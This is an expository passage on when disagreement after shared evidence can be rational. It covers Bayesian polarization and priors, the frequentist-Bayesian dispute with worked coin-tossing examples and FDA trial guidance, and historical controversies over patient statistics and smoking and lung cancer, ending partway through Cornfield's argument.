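Many psychologists have regarded it as plainly irrational for two people to become more opposed after seeing the same evidence. In the best-known experiment, published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both groups became surer of their original views.

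Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence drives two people apart over a claim exactly when it has a likelihood ratio above 1 for the person who thinks the claim more probable and below 1 for the other. They show that this can happen even to people who begin in agreement. Suppose Clara gives some event a probability of 90 per cent, Hugo gives it 10 per cent, and someone is about to toss a fair coin that has nothing to do with the event. Both give a probability of one half to the claim that either the event happens and the coin lands heads, or the event doesn't happen and the coin lands tails. If the coin then lands heads, Clara is right to raise her probability for the claim to 90 per cent, and Hugo is right to lower his to 10.

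Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, ask when the same evidence can move people's beliefs apart even though they agree about how the evidence comes about. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, their beliefs must move in the same direction. If it also depends on a third factor, and they have different priors about that factor, their beliefs may move apart. In one example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

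Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty experiment. Suppose Alice thinks the death penalty deters crime, Bob thinks it doesn't, and each believes that most experts hold the opposite view. Both also think that studies usually find the truth when most experts are right, but that biased research makes the results no better than chance when most experts are wrong. One study on each side is then a sign that the experts are wrong, so both Alice and Bob take it as support for their own view. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues use, Alice's confidence rises from 80 per cent to about 88, and so does Bob's confidence in the opposite view. They don't claim that the people in the experiment reasoned like this, only that the results don't rule it out. They also simulated 20,000 randomly chosen situations for each of several structures of this kind, and people moved apart in roughly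 5 to 12 per cent of them.

Their experiment tested 417 people on a diagnosis problem with two conflicting test results. Everyone saw the same chart of how common four diseases were, but different groups saw different pairs of results. By Bayes' rule, some participants should have become more certain, some less certain and some neither. When participants were also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 per cent of the group that should have become more certain did so, compared with 22 per cent of the group that should have stayed equally certain. Without that question, the most common response in the group that should have become more certain was to become less certain. The paper calls these results "qualified support". People respond to their priors in roughly the right direction, but many don't follow Bayes' rule, so it would be rash to assume that real polarization is usually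 rational.

There are also limits to how far ideal reasoners can polarize. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, finds that public information can drive Bayesians apart on every issue at once, but that stronger kinds of polarization, in which their beliefs diverge on more than the separate issues, are impossible. A standard Bayesian also can't expect their opinion to move in a particular direction. If Hugo expects next year's evidence to make him more confident on average, he should be more confident now. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that people often can predict which way their opinions will go, and that this can be rational only if their evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how they should respond to it. If so, the simplest Bayesian models leave out part of how people polarize.

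### Certainty of one's own success

The merging theorems have a counterpart for a single person. A Bayesian assigns probability 1 to eventually finding the truth about any question that the evidence would settle in the end. Belot (2013) objects in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this makes arrogance a requirement of rationality.

Belot's main example is someone who sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it represents a rational number, in which case it eventually repeats. No finite stretch of digits can settle this, because every stretch could continue either way. Belot calls the person open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some further digits would push her probability that the number is rational above one half and others would push it below. Such a person can be misled forever. Someone could show her digits from a repeating sequence until she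 thinks the number is probably rational, then digits from a non-repeating one until she thinks it probably isn't, and keep alternating. Belot proves that sequences that would keep her changing her mind are typical in a topological sense, yet she must give probability zero to meeting one.

*Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues in reply that the worry mostly disappears if one takes these theorems to be about a large but finite number of observations. Bayesians can also reply by not accepting countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite list of incompatible events, the probability that at least one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. They can then allow a person to doubt that she will find the truth. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is typical in Belot's own sense for several natural kinds of problem,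 but that any sufficiently complex kind includes problems where it isn't.

A Bayesian can also ask why topology should guide confidence. Topology and probability measure the size of a set in different ways, and Belot notes that a set can be negligible by one standard and overwhelmingly large by the other. But he seems right that the theorems offer limited reassurance to two people who disagree. Clara's certainty that she and Hugo will both find the truth comes from her prior, which is part of what they disagree about.

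### Whether some priors are irrational

Even if the rules of probability permit permanent disagreement, further rules might exclude the priors that cause it. One proposal is *regularity*, which requires people to give every possibility a probability above zero. This would rule out the version of Hugo who could never change his mind. It works when there are finitely many possibilities, but Nielsen and Stewart point out that no prior can meet it when there are too many, as with every possible bias of a coin. Requiring absolute continuity is no better, because someone would first have to say whose prior to match. The Principal Principle, which requires people to match their probabilities to any objective chances they know, usually fixes only a small part of a prior.

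Belot cites a more discouraging result. In any reasonable space with uncountably many possibilities, every prior gives probability zero to some set that is overwhelmingly large in the topological sense. Everyone therefore starts with some strong bias that no evidence could correct, so nobody can criticize Hugo just for having one.

*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* concludes that theories of learning need real restrictions on people's beliefs, and recommends basing those restrictions on evidence about how people behave rather than on rationality. The philosopher John Earman suggested that decisions about what to give probability zero may help define a scientific community. On this view, geologists would agree in the long run partly because anyone who gave different possibilities a probability of zero wouldn't count as a geologist. Nielsen and Stewart say this comes close to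 begging the question, since it makes scientists' agreement about what is possible true by definition. Earman's suggestion also looks much like the relativism that Kusch defends.

A more modest rule seems defensible: when a dispute has only a few rival claims and people can name them, nobody has to give any of them a probability of exactly zero. Hugo can say that the attribution to Vermeer is very improbable and lose nothing by leaving room for doubt. He can't use the rule to decide whether 0.1 per cent is too low, but that doesn't matter in the worked example, because 20 opinions were enough to make up for his low starting probability.

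### Which disagreements are deep

Clara and Hugo's original disagreement is ordinary, however far apart they start, because they agree on what each opinion shows. Their disagreement can stay ordinary even if they disagree about what an opinion shows, as long as they accept some evidence about its source, as Hugo does when the dealer shows him an unfavourable opinion.

Two conditions correspond to a deep disagreement. In the first, one person gives the disputed claim a probability of exactly zero and the other doesn't, which resembles a clash over a hinge that one of them holds with complete certainty. In the second, they disagree about what the evidence means, and no possible evidence would resolve this because each person's beliefs about the claim and the source, taken together, predict the same observations as the other's.

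Nielsen and Stewart doubt that radical disagreement can be treated as a failure of absolute continuity, a general form of the zero condition. They object that people at zero and one in a million would then disagree radically, while people at 1 per cent and 99 per cent would not. That is odd if "radical" describes how far apart people are, but less odd if it describes depth, since 14 favourable opinions with a ratio of 2 would take someone from 1 per cent to above 99, while no number of them would move someone from zero. They also object that the relation can hold in one direction only, so that Clara would disagree radically with Hugo but he would not disagree radically with her. This seems acceptable too, because evidence might persuade one of them but could never persuade the other.

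Few people assign exactly zero probability to a claim they reject, and those who say nothing would persuade them may just not have thought of what would. Deep disagreement is therefore probably more often about what the evidence means. A creationist's disagreement with a geologist becomes deep in this way if he goes from distrusting particular laboratories to distrusting every method that gives a great age, even though his prior for an old Earth may be no lower than before.

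Neither condition covers moral disputes such as those over abortion and quotas. To apply the model, the parties would have to assign probabilities to moral claims and agree on which observations count as evidence for or against them, and nobody has shown how to do that.

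## The dispute between frequentist and Bayesian statistics

Clara and Hugo can compare their reasoning step by step because both use Bayes' rule to judge whether a painting is genuine. Frequentists, who dominated statistics for most of the twentieth century, accept Bayes' rule as a theorem but think it is the wrong tool for judging most scientific hypotheses. Frequentists and Bayesians disagree about what a probability is and what makes a method of inference good, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the same data.

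### Two ideas of probability

To a frequentist, a probability is how often something happens over a long run of repetitions. A coin's chance of landing heads is fixed, and the coin is either fair or not, so a frequentist gives no probability to the claim that it is fair. Frequentists instead use probabilities to describe methods. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the standard theory of tests, wrote that they wanted rules which ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong" (quoted in Mayo 2024).

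Such a test needs a null hypothesis, for instance that a coin is fair, and a rule for rejecting it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and failing to reject a false one is a Type II error. The tester limits the Type I error rate, often to 5 per cent, and then looks for the rule with the fewest Type II errors. The usual tool is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting only when the p-value is 0.05 or less keeps the Type I error rate at or below 5 per cent.

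To a Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief, so the claim that a coin is fair can have a probability of 50 per cent. Bayesians require degrees of belief to be coherent, which means they must obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives 60 per cent to rain tomorrow and 60 per cent to no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. They would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. People whose degrees of belief are coherent can't lose in this way.

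Bayesians weigh data with a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for two hypotheses. A hypothesis such as "the coin is biased" covers many possible biases, so Bayesians average the likelihood over them, using a prior for how probable each one is.

### Nine heads and three tails

A standard example of the conflict appears in a 1976 paper by the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley and L. D. Phillips, and *Demystify Lindley's Paradox by Interpreting P-value as Posterior Probability* (2020) works through it. Suppose Rachel, a frequentist, and Owen, a Bayesian, suspect that a coin favours heads. Their assistant tosses it and reports nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss, but doesn't say why she stopped.

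If Rachel decided beforehand to toss the coin 12 times, the results at least as extreme as hers are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. A fair coin can produce 4,096 equally probable sequences of 12 tosses, and 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299 of them have 9 or more heads. The p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073, so she doesn't reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

If the assistant had decided to stop at the third tail, the results at least as extreme as hers are those with nine or more heads by that point. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which is true of 1 + 11 + 55 = 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences. The p-value is now 0.033, so Rachel rejects the hypothesis.

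Owen writes θ for the coin's chance of landing heads. The probability of the assistant's result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if she planned 12 tosses, and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if she was waiting for the third tail. Here 220 and 55 are the numbers of possible orders of the tosses under each plan, and they cancel in the Bayes factor because they don't depend on θ. For a fair coin, θ⁹(1 − θ)³ is 1/4,096. For a biased coin, he treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally probable, so the average of θ⁹(1 − θ)³ is 1/2,860. The Bayes factor is therefore 4,096/2,860, or about 1.4 in favour of bias, which raises his probability that the coin is biased from 50 to 59 per cent. If he considered only coins that favour heads, the factor would be 2.7, but the assistant's plan would still make no difference.

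Owen's calculation obeys the *likelihood principle*. The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. According to the principle, this function contains all the evidence in the data, so two results provide the same evidence if their likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor. Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, quotes Savage's 1962 version. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds the condition that the stopping rule must not depend on the unknown quantity. If the assistant knew the coin's bias and let it influence when she stopped, her stopping would be evidence about the coin.

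Owen thinks Rachel's answer shouldn't depend on what the assistant intended. Her two p-values differ only because they include different results that never happened, and the assistant's intention determines which ones she includes. Rachel thinks Owen ignores how the data came about. An error rate belongs to a procedure, and tossing a coin 12 times is a different procedure from tossing it until the third tail, even if both produce the same sequence.

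### The case for coherence

Savage supported the Bayesian side by proving that a person whose choices satisfy certain conditions, such as ranking options consistently, chooses as though they had definite probabilities and maximised expected benefit. Anyone who keeps the same prior whatever the stopping rule, and updates by Bayes' rule, will obey the likelihood principle. A frequentist can accept all this as an account of personal decisions and still deny that a scientific report should express one person's degrees of belief.

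Frequentists find it harder to answer cases in which p-values depend on what might have happened. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) retells one by the statistician John Pratt. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician calculates a p-value. The statistician then learns that the engineer's meter reads no higher than 10. None of the readings reached 10, but his calculation assumed that higher readings were possible, so he has to redo it. She tells him that she would have used a second meter for any higher voltage, and he decides that the original p-value was correct. The next day she discovers that the second meter was broken, and he says he will need a new analysis, even though the readings have not changed.

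Chugg and colleagues describe a similar problem in a clinical trial. Researchers plan to test 50 patients and get a p-value of 0.1. If their boss would have paid for 30 more patients had the first 50 turned out differently, the p-value is invalid, even though the trial ends at 50. Researchers can rarely know what their boss would have done.

### The case for error control

Frequentists can reply with an example that Savage himself made famous. A researcher wants to know whether some average differs from zero, and keeps collecting data until the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. Even if the average is exactly zero, the researcher will eventually get such a result with probability 1. Mayo reports that Savage and two colleagues accepted this in 1963, but maintained that the final data should be interpreted exactly as if the researcher had planned that sample size from the start.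 Even checking just twice, halfway through and at the end, raises the false alarm rate from 5 to about 8 per cent, and checking five times at equal intervals raises it to about 14.

Mayo argues that this affects the evidence in the case at hand, as well as the long run. Under her *severity requirement*, data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have found it false if it were false. Suppose a drug trial finds no benefit, and the researcher then searches the patients by age, sex, income and medical history until he finds a group in which treated patients did better. A hypothesis made to fit that group can have a large Bayes factor. Mayo compares the researcher to a marksman who draws a target around a cluster of bullet holes. The search would probably have found some group like this even if the drug were useless, so the hypothesis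 hasn't passed a severe test.

Mayo also objects that a Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses someone has put forward. Seeing one white swan gives an infinite Bayes factor for "90 per cent of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests whether the figure is 90 per cent.

Bayesians have a good answer to part of this. If Owen fixes his prior before the first toss, a fair coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever giving him a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of bias. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values* (2024) similarly finds that someone who tosses a fair coin until the result is far from half heads is certain to get a tiny p-value, but unlikely to get a large likelihood ratio against fairness. Mayo's examples in which a Bayesian is certain to go wrong use either a flat prior over an unlimited range or an alternative chosen to fit the data.

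The drug trial is a more serious problem. A Bayesian who knew that the researcher had searched 40 groups could allow for this by giving a low prior to an effect in any one of them. But the Bayesian would have to be told about the search, because the likelihood ratio for the one reported group doesn't reflect it. Mayo adds that a low prior misidentifies the fault, which is that the search could do little to expose an error, however believable the claim was.

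### Lindley's paradox

With many tosses, Rachel and Owen can reach opposite conclusions. Lindley described this in 1957, although *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that Harold Jeffreys, another Bayesian, had already set out the facts in 1939.

Suppose the coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses. For a fair coin, the standard deviation of the number of heads is 50, so the result is two standard deviations above the expected 5,000. The two-sided p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin gives a result at least this far from 5,000 in either direction, is about 0.046. Rachel rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

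Owen calculates that a fair coin gives exactly 5,100 heads about once in 926 experiments. If the coin is biased and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally probable, every number of heads from 0 to 10,000 is equally probable, so 5,100 has a probability of 1 in 10,001. The Bayes factor is therefore about 11 in favour of the fair coin. If Owen started with even odds, he is now 92 per cent sure that the coin is fair.

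The gap grows with the number of tosses. In each row of the table, the number of heads is two standard deviations above half, so the usual approximation gives a p-value of 0.046.

| Tosses | Heads | Share of heads | Bayes factor for the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 51% | 10.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 50.1% | 108 |

Owen thinks that Rachel ignores how poorly the alternative predicts the result. Getting 5,100 heads is improbable if the coin is fair, but about 11 times less probable if every bias is equally likely. Rachel thinks that Owen's conclusion comes from his prior. He gave half of his probability to a single value and spread the rest over all values, including ones such as 20 or 80 per cent, nearly all of which the data rule out. If he had spread that second half evenly between 48 and 52 per cent, the Bayes factor would have been about 2.3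 in favour of bias. Savage and his colleagues accepted that a test of an exact value is rarely appropriate unless that value deserves special initial credence.

Mayo's severity is more informative than a verdict of "reject". In her example, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the true mean is above 150 passes with a severity of 0.98, above 151 with 0.84, and above 153 with only 0.16. Owen's coin landed heads 51 per cent of the time, with a standard error of half a percentage point, so the same severities apply. The claim that its chance of heads is above 50.5 per cent has a severity of 0.84, and the claim that it is above 51.5 per cent has a severity of only 0.16. A severe tester would conclude that the coin is slightly biased.

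Wijayatunga (2025) argues in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that the paradox arises because people use an exact value to stand for a small range of acceptable ones. Testing the range instead removes much of the conflict. If Rachel and Owen asked whether the coin's chance of heads is within two percentage points of one half, both would conclude that it is.

More tosses would usually settle the original question as well. If the chance of heads is 51 per cent, a million tosses will produce about 510,000 heads, 20 standard deviations above half, and both will conclude that the coin is biased. If the coin is exactly fair, Owen will become steadily surer of it, but Rachel will still have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is biased, no matter how large the experiment is. She can avoid this by using a stricter threshold in larger experiments.

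### How deep the disagreement is

Rachel and Owen agree about the tosses and the formulas, and each can check the other's arithmetic. They disagree about the likelihood principle, a standard of evidence that determines whether results that never happened have any bearing on the evidence. Their disagreement is deep in this respect because no number of tosses can settle it.

In 1962, Allan Birnbaum tried to settle the dispute by arguing that the likelihood principle follows from two principles that many frequentists accept. The first is that if someone chooses at random between two instruments, only the one they use matters. The second is that a summary of the data is as good as the data if it keeps everything relevant to the unknown quantity. Mayo argues that his proof is unsound.

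Birnbaum later turned away from likelihood as an account of evidence because it can't limit the probability of misleading conclusions, except when the unknown quantity has only two possible values. According to Mayo, the philosopher Ian Hacking and the statistician George Barnard had also given up accounts of evidence based on likelihood alone by about 1972. Mayo is a party to the dispute, but these are better examples than Fogelin's of people who changed their minds about a standard of evidence for reasons they could state.

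The two schools also have far more in common than a creationist and a geologist do. If Owen treats every θ as equally probable, giving no special weight to exact fairness, 5,100 heads in 10,000 tosses make him 95 per cent sure that θ lies between 50.02 and 51.98 per cent. Rachel's 95 per cent confidence interval has the same limits, but for her the figure means that intervals built by her method contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The two schools' estimates usually agree when samples are large and priors are smooth, for much the same reason that shared evidence brings Bayesians with different priors closer together.

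Both schools also accept calibration as a check. If someone makes many claims with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent of them should be true. Suppose a mint makes half of its coins exactly fair and gives the others biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. About 92 per cent of the coins that land heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses will be fair, which matches Owen's figure. Rachel can accept this and reply that nobody knows of such a mint. She wants an error rate that holds for every coin, and a fair coin will fail her test about 5 per cent of the time whatever else the mint produces. The schools mainly disagree about whether a method should work well on average, given a prior, or for each possible value of the unknown quantity.

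Not all Bayesians agree with Owen. "Objective" Bayesians choose priors by formal rules instead of personal judgement. These rules can depend on the design of the experiment, so following them sometimes violates the likelihood principle. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) uses this approach to produce a Bayes factor that no longer grows with the sample size. Lindley objected to such priors in 1972, asking why someone's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment they will use to measure it.

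### Methods that combine the two

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defend a mixed approach in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) describes how a statistician using this approach builds a model with Bayesian methods, tries hard to falsify it, and revises it when it fails. Gelman regards the approach as essentially error-statistical, although he admits that its philosophy is underdeveloped. The approach drops the idea that science consists of updating the probabilities of a fixed list of hypotheses.

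Another way to narrow the dispute is for frequentists to minimise a weighted sum of the Type I and Type II error rates, instead of fixing the Type I rate at 5 per cent. *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels* (2013) shows that this removes the conflict over stopping rules. Suppose Rachel tests a fair coin against one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. She should then reject fairness whenever the likelihood ratio in favour of the biased coin exceeds the weight on Type I errors divided by the weight on Type II errors. Nine heads and three tails give a ratio of 4.8 under either of the assistant's plans, so her verdict is the same.

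E-values are a more recent proposal, which statisticians have studied intensively since about 2020. Chugg and colleagues explain them as winnings in a bet against the null hypothesis. Suppose Rachel is testing whether a coin is fair. She starts with £1 and, before each toss, stakes half her money on heads at even odds, so each head multiplies her money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5. If the coin is fair, she can't expect to make a profit, whatever her stopping rule, and the probability that she will ever reach £20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore reject fairness at the 5 per cent level as soon as she reaches £20.

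After nine heads and three tails, Rachel has £4.81. This is her e-value, and it equals the likelihood ratio of 4.8 for a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. It doesn't depend on the assistant's plan, and it is too small for her to reject fairness. Owen's Bayes factor of 1.4 in favour of bias is also an e-value, because he compared a single exact hypothesis with an alternative whose prior he had fixed in advance. The researchers whose trial had a p-value of 0.1 could properly add 30 patients by multiplying the e-value from the first 50 by the e-value from the next 30.

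However, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) notes that tests that remain valid at any stopping time have less power, so they are more likely to miss real effects. In the coin example, the e-value corresponds to a weak p-value of 0.21. The tests are also not entirely new. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that they are formally equivalent to methods that statisticians already use in trials whose design changes as data arrive.

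E-values also don't resolve the disagreement about principle. Chugg and colleagues compare them with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria drawn from the rival traditions, and find that e-values don't in general satisfy the strict likelihood principle. Analysts who choose different bets can also get different e-values from the same data, so choosing a bet raises some of the same questions as choosing a prior.

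### Bayesian methods in drug trials

Regulators have had to decide what evidence to accept while statisticians argued. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration published non-binding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis in trials that test whether a drug is safe and effective.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, explains that a company might define a trial's success as a high enough probability, given the data, that the drug's benefit exceeds some worthwhile amount. The company can set these thresholds so that the Type I error rate stays within a limit, as a frequentist would want. If the FDA agrees, the company can instead judge the design by Bayesian measures, such as the probability of a correct decision averaged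 over a prior. The first option corresponds to Rachel's demand for an error rate that holds for every coin, and the second to Owen's average over the mint.

The choice of prior can change a trial's result considerably. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients in earlier trials recovered without a new drug. In the new trial, 15 of 50 untreated patients (30 per cent) and 18 of 50 treated patients (36 per cent) recover. If the drug's maker counts the earlier patients in full, the recovery rate without the drug falls to 35 in 150, or 23 per cent, and the drug's apparent advantage rises from 6 points to 13. Counting them is legitimate if they were similar to the new patients, but misleading if they were sicker. *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (Undark, 2026) reports that Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, worries that researchers will use this freedom to massage their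 results. The FDA asks companies to specify and justify their priors in advance, and to show how much the priors affect the results.

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who advised the FDA on the draft, objects from the Bayesian side. Ji reports that Harrell thinks tying Bayesian decisions to frequentist error rates causes confusion, because people deciding about a drug need to know the probability that it works, not the long-run rate of false alarms.

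The FDA has worked around the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians without resolving it. A company can submit a Bayesian analysis without accepting the likelihood principle, and a reviewer can ask for its Type I error rate without rejecting the principle. In a simple trial with a flat prior and a single analysis at the end, the choice of school hardly matters, because a 97.5 per cent probability that the drug is better than the control corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.025. The choice matters when a company checks the data repeatedly or borrows from earlier trials. A result can then meet one school's standard but not the other's, so the company and the FDA have to agree beforehand which standard will apply.

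## Disputes over new kinds of scientific evidence

Researchers sometimes offer a kind of evidence that their colleagues have never had to judge, and the colleagues dispute whether it proves anything. This differs from the disagreement between frequentists and Bayesians, who may interpret a result differently but accept that it is evidence. Doctors argued over patient counts in the 1830s and statistical studies of smoking in the 1950s, and mathematicians have argued over computer proofs since 1976.

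### Counting patients

Doctors in early nineteenth-century Paris judged treatments by their experience of individual patients and by theories of how disease works. François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and he treated them with leeches on the skin over the organ. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*.

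Pierre Louis, who had collected case notes for years in a Paris hospital, doubted Broussais's theory. He picked out 77 patients who had been healthy before catching the same form of pneumonia. Doctors had first bled 41 of them in the first four days of illness and the other 36 between the fifth and ninth days. The early group was ill for three fewer days on average, but 44 per cent of them died, compared with 25 per cent of the late group. Louis called the difference in deaths "startling and apparently absurd".

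He then looked for other explanations. The patients bled on the first day included more people over 50, who were more likely to die anyway. Those bled late might already have been past the worst, so he compared the two groups' symptoms, but found no difference in severity. He concluded that bleeding had a limited use, mainly in severe cases. His figures couldn't have shown that bleeding was useless, because he had no untreated patients for comparison. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a digest of the time, counts 78 cases and 28 deaths and notes that he bled every patient.

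Louis asked doctors to trust totals that left out the details they had learned to look for in each patient. The Paris Academy of Medicine debated this "numerical method" in 1837, and Risueño d'Amador, a professor at Montpellier, made the main objection. He argued that an insurer may know that 100 of every 1,000 ships will sink, but not which ones, because that depends on the age of the ship, the skill of the captain and the weather. Similarly, a doctor can't predict from an average what will happen to a particular patient. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals, &c* reported that another critic, Double, told the Academy that statistics had become a fashion and had forced its way into medicine.

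D'Amador was right that an average doesn't identify the patients who will recover. But a doctor who relies on experience also groups patients, from memory, when he expects one to respond as similar patients did. Louis had made this point in 1835. He wrote that every method has difficulty forming groups of similar cases. He added that nobody can assess a single case exactly, and that "it is precisely on this account that enumeration becomes necessary". A reviewer of *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* wrote in 1836 that a busy doctor may learn from his own cases, but only statistics can convince anyone else.

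Louis was on weaker ground in claiming that the remaining differences between his patients would cancel out. As the James Lind Library points out, he could have been confident of this only if he had assigned patients to the two groups at random. His groups were also small. In 1840 another French doctor, Jules Gavarret, used probability theory to work out how large a difference had to be before chance became an unlikely explanation, and he wanted odds of 212 to 1. For death rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ patients, his rule requires the difference to exceed

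2 × √(2p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + 2p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For Louis's two groups this comes to 30 percentage points, and the actual difference was 19.

Some doctors also used counting to defend bleeding. Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, an enthusiast for statistics, bled his patients heavily and repeatedly and cited his own results in support. He and Louis could still disagree about whose patients had been sicker to begin with, but that was an ordinary disagreement that better records might settle.

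It is hard to say whose minds Louis changed. Broussais's theories had lost support before Louis's book appeared in 1835, and the James Lind Library finds the book's effect on practice difficult to assess. A reviewer of *Medical and Physiological Commentaries* thought Louis's scheme of counting "immeasurably over-rated". Another reviewer, discussing the *Memoirs of the Medical Society of Observation, of Paris* in 1838, accepted counting in the parts of medical science that allow exact calculation, but opposed extending it carelessly to the treatment of patients.

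Later researchers answered the objection about unequal groups by changing how they assigned patients to treatments. Louis had imagined giving one treatment to 500 patients "taken indiscriminately" and another to 500 others. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that used random numbers to choose which patients received the drug. D'Amador's objection still applies to such trials, since a drug that helps most patients may harm the next one, but doctors now see this as a reason to study smaller groups of patients rather than to stop counting.

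### Smoking and lung cancer

Austin Bradford Hill, the statistician behind the streptomycin trial, was also studying lung cancer. Annual deaths from the disease in England and Wales had risen from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. A randomized trial was impossible because nobody could order people to smoke for decades, so Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, started with people who already had the disease and asked about their past.

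Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in 20 London hospitals and 709 patients without cancer, matched by sex and age group. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without cancer. Among the men who smoked, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day or the equivalent, compared with 13.5 per cent of those without cancer.

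This design allows researchers to compare risks but not to measure them, because they choose how many patients of each kind to interview. Suppose that a population has S smokers with a risk of r₁ and N non-smokers with a risk of r₀. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers is r₁S/(r₀N) among people with the disease and, if the disease is rare, about S/N among people without it. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives about r₁/r₀. For the men in the study, the ratios are 647/2 and 622/27, so smokers had about 14 times the risk of non-smokers. This estimate is rough because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer.

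Many scientists expected causal claims to come from experiments, but Doll and Hill had only interviews, which could be biased. The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer and might have recorded heavier smoking for them. Doll and Hill checked this with 209 patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These patients' recorded smoking habits matched those of people without the disease, which is hard to explain if the interviewers' beliefs were affecting the answers. Doll and Hill also reasoned that lung cancer couldn't have caused the smoking, because people had always started smoking before their symptoms appeared. They could think of no common cause, and concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer.

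Their most distinguished critic was Ronald Fisher, who had developed the theory of randomised experiments and many of the statistical tests that Doll and Hill used. He was also a paid adviser to the tobacco manufacturers. Fisher (1959) argued in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* that an association found without an experiment could always have two other explanations. An early stage of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or the same genes might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

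Fisher supported the genetic explanation with data on twins. Among German men, 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 pairs of non-identical twins. A critic suggested that identical twins copy each other. Fisher then obtained English data, mostly on women, that included identical twins separated at or soon after birth. Only 4 of 27 separated pairs differed in their habits, about the same proportion as the 5 of 26 pairs that had grown up together.

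Fisher also pointed out that 61.6 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 per cent of the other smokers. If smoke causes lung cancer, one would expect more cancer among people who inhale it. Fisher asked for the figures at each level of smoking. If inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men with cancer should have been inhalers, but 399 were. He remarked that anyone who inferred causes from associations ought to recommend inhaling as a protection against cancer.

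The challenge was fair, since a natural prediction of the theory had failed. Doll and Hill had reported the result in 1950, called it anomalous, and suggested waiting until someone knew where in the lungs smoke particles settle. Most later studies did find more lung cancer among inhalers. Fisher's remark about protection was also a good warning against relying on a single association, but that warning applied equally to his own use of the inhaling data.

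Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, published in 1959 and reprinted in 2009, answered the genetic explanation by calculating what it would require. They imagined that smoking is harmless, but that smokers more often produce a "hormone X" that causes lung cancer. Suppose that a proportion p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have the hormone, and that the risk of lung cancer is r₁ with the hormone and r₀ without it. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

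R = (r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)) / (r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀))

If r₀ were zero, R would equal p₁/p₀. Adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a fraction greater than 1 brings it closer to 1, so R can't exceed p₁/p₀. If smokers have nine times the risk, the hormone must be at least nine times as common among them. If half of smokers have it, at most 5.6 per cent of non-smokers can. The hormone must also multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold by itself, because the top of the fraction can't exceed r₁ and the bottom can't be less than r₀.

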